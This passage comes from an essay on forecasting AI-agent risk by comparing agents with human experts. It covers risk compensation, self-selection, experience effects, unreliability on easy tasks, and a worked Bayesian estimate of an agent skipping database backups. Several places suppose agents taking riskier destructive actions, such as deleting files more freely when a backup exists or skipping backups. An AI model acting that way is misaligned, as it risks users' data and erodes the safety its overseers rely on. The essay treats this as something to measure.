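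The effect could be larger or smaller for AI agents than for human experts. A surgeon who takes on hard operations has less time for easy ones, but a company can run as many copies of a capable agent as it will pay for. The average job might even get easier while total exposure to risk grows.

The evidence that people take more risks when they are made safer is mixed. In the 1980s, K. M. Aschenbrenner and Bernhard Biehl studied a Munich taxi fleet in which some cars had anti-lock brakes. Those cars had about as many accidents as the rest, and their drivers turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less well. But a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that the laws saved lives, with no significant evidence that drivers had become more careless.

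Agents might behave like the taxi drivers, for example by deleting files more freely when they know a backup exists. Researchers could easily test this by telling only half of a group of agents about a backup. However, added safety is more likely to be lost through changes in users' behavior. Kahneman and Klein mention evidence that human operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. A user who stops reviewing a safer agent's work saves time but loses some of the added safety.

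### Bodies, careers and survival

Montserrat Gomà-i-Freixanet found in 1991 that people in physically risky sports, including Himalayan climbers, scored higher on sensation seeking than a comparison group. They chose these sports partly because they liked danger. An agent doesn't choose its field, so a forecaster should remove the effect of this self-selection from any human accident record before comparing it with an agent's. Customers might prefer models that finish jobs boldly, which would also favour risk-taking, but that is a different mechanism and would need its own evidence.

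Paul Craig's book *The Killing Zone* (2001) argues that private pilots are in most danger between about 50 and 350 hours of flying, when they have gained confidence but not much judgement. But a count of accidents at each level of experience partly reflects how many pilots are at that level. William Knecht of the US Federal Aviation Administration reanalysed the question in 2013 and concluded that the period of high risk may extend well beyond 2,000 hours. AI models of middling capability could turn out to be the most dangerous, but Craig's finding is not a reason to expect it, because a pilot builds up flying hours and confidence together, while a new model can start out far more skilled than the last with no history of its own.

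Curtis Breslin and Peter Smith reported in 2006 that workers in Ontario were more than three times as likely to be injured in their first month in a job as after a year. Part of a fall like this can occur because higher-risk workers are more likely to leave, even if nobody learns to work more safely. Suppose half of a workforce has the same 1% chance of injury every year, the other half has the same 20% chance, and everyone who is injured leaves. The injury rate then falls from 10.5% in the first year to 5.9% in the sixth.

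An agent without memory between jobs can't build up knowledge of local hazards, however skilled it is. A forecaster should therefore compare it with a brilliant contractor on the first day, who doesn't yet know which server holds the customers' data. If the company keeps good notes for its agents, they may gain some of the improvement that human workers get from time in the job.

### The missing floor

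These comparisons mostly assume that someone who can do the hard parts of a job can also do the easy parts. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count reproducible performance as a mark of expertise. For example, a client who has watched a mountain guide lead a difficult climb seldom needs to check the guide's knots.

Language models are not as dependable on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all four variants. Given several tries, they could solve at least one question in every group,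 so they mostly had the ability but did not use it every time.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and failing it would look absurd. Their figures therefore can't show how often models fail at everyday easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. An agent that types commands on a server may therefore be steadier than one that reads a screen.

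*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a much larger gap on visual puzzles such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three human volunteers averaged 96.1%. The six models tested solved mostly different puzzles, so one model's record is weak evidence about another's. Newer models may do better.

Human experts also have gaps in their skills, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise and consider the norm. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable can be poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. But these gaps tend to appear where a task is unfamiliar or feedback is scarce, so an outsider can often guess where they are. A model, by contrast, can fail at steps so simple that nobody thinks to check them.

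Skill on hard tasks is weaker evidence of reliability on easy ones for an AI agent than for a human expert. A guide who handles dangerous terrain well is probably also careful on the easy path, but an agent that finds an obscure security flaw may still fail to notice that a folder doesn't exist. Small lapses add up over a long job, so a forecaster has to measure the easy steps separately, and more than once.

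### The case for human data, and the case against

Although many findings about human experts fail the test, human research is still useful to forecasters. Psychologists and safety researchers have tested some mechanisms for decades, in settings where people died, and agents have no comparable record of rare disasters. Human research is also a source of ideas that are easy to try. In Klein's "premortem", for instance, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. People think of more objections when they treat the failure as certain. A developer could have an agent run a premortem before every irreversible command and count how many bad commands it withdraws.

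Findings about the people around the agent are also useful because they need little extrapolation. Users who grow complacent, managers who reward speed and clients who hand over harder jobs are still human.

Recent comparisons give limited support to another argument, that models should share human habits because they learned from human writing. *CogGym* (2026) measures how well models reproduce people's judgements in published psychology experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments, but all the leading models fell far short of the best achievable match. Their answers were too confident and varied too little. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) applied eleven tests of this kind to nine models and also found distinct failures, including a model that repeated its own answers 22 percentage points more often than people repeated theirs.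 Training on human text is a reason to test a model for a human habit, but it is not enough for a forecaster to assume the model has it.

The first objection to comparing agents with human experts is that saying an agent "panicked" or "got tired" suggests a human cause, and therefore human remedies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a comparison can steer a whole field in this way. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the colours in the light for musical patterns. Quantum theory later explained the colours in an entirely different way. Researchers who think of agents as nervous or ambitious employees may likewise design tests that only find nervous or ambitious behaviour.

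An even bigger problem is that forecasters can choose the human example that fits what they already expect. Someone who expects careful agents can cite airline pilots, and someone who expects reckless ones can cite teenage drivers. The literature on human risk-taking is so large that it contains support for almost any forecast. Naming the mechanism first makes selective citing harder, because a forecaster who cites airline pilots must then say what makes pilots careful and whether the agent shares it. Writing down the prediction before seeing the agent's results also helps, as does keeping a list of the human findings that failed to transfer.

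On balance, human findings seem worth using as starting estimates, provided that the forecaster lets measurements of agents override them.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a company wants to predict how often a new agent will skip a backup before changing a database. All the numbers in this example are invented. The agent skips the backup 5% of the time when it sees no record of past jobs. Human engineers doing the same job skip it twice as often after fifty uneventful changes as they did at first. The company plans to show the agent a record of its own past jobs, so the agent's rate might double to 10% or stay at 5%.

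The transfer test gives a mixed answer. An agent can take past success as a sign of safety, but a reasoning model may also notice that fifty safe changes prove little. The forecaster therefore gives the human finding a 50% chance of transferring:

forecast before testing = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 5% = 7.5%

Next, the company runs 200 test jobs in which the agent first reads a record of fifty uneventful ones. It skips the backup in 13 of them and makes it in 187. The forecaster compares how probable this result is at each rate:

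probability at 10% ÷ probability at 5% = (0.10 ÷ 0.05)^13 × (0.90 ÷ 0.95)^187 ≈ 1/3

The result is about three times as probable if the rate stayed at 5%. Even odds become odds of one to three, so the chance that the human finding transfers falls from 50% to 25%:

forecast after testing = 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 5% = 6.25%

A forecaster who started at 80% would end at 57%, so the starting estimate still matters after 200 jobs. It would matter much less after 2,000. If the agent skipped 130 backups in 2,000 jobs, neither 5% nor 10% would fit well, and the forecaster should use the measured rate of 6.5%. That rate would suggest a weaker version of the human effect.

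The company cares less about skipped backups than about lost data, which are too rare to measure directly. Suppose one job in 500 contains an error that only a backup could undo. Then:

chance of losing data per job = 6.25% × 1/500 = 1 in 8,000

A test of 200 jobs would almost certainly include no such loss. The human finding is useful here because it identifies an earlier step, skipping the backup, that happens often enough to count. The calculation assumes that the agent makes errors equally often whether or not it skips the backup. If haste causes both the errors and the skipped backups, the true risk is higher than calculated. The agent may also behave differently in real work than in the test.

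Over 10,000 jobs, the forecast is 1.25 losses. It would be 1 if the human finding did not transfer at all and 2 if it transferred fully. But if the company is pleased enough with the agent to give it 100,000 jobs, the forecast rises to 12.5. The forecaster would probably learn more by asking about the company's plans than by refining the estimate of how often the agent skips a backup.
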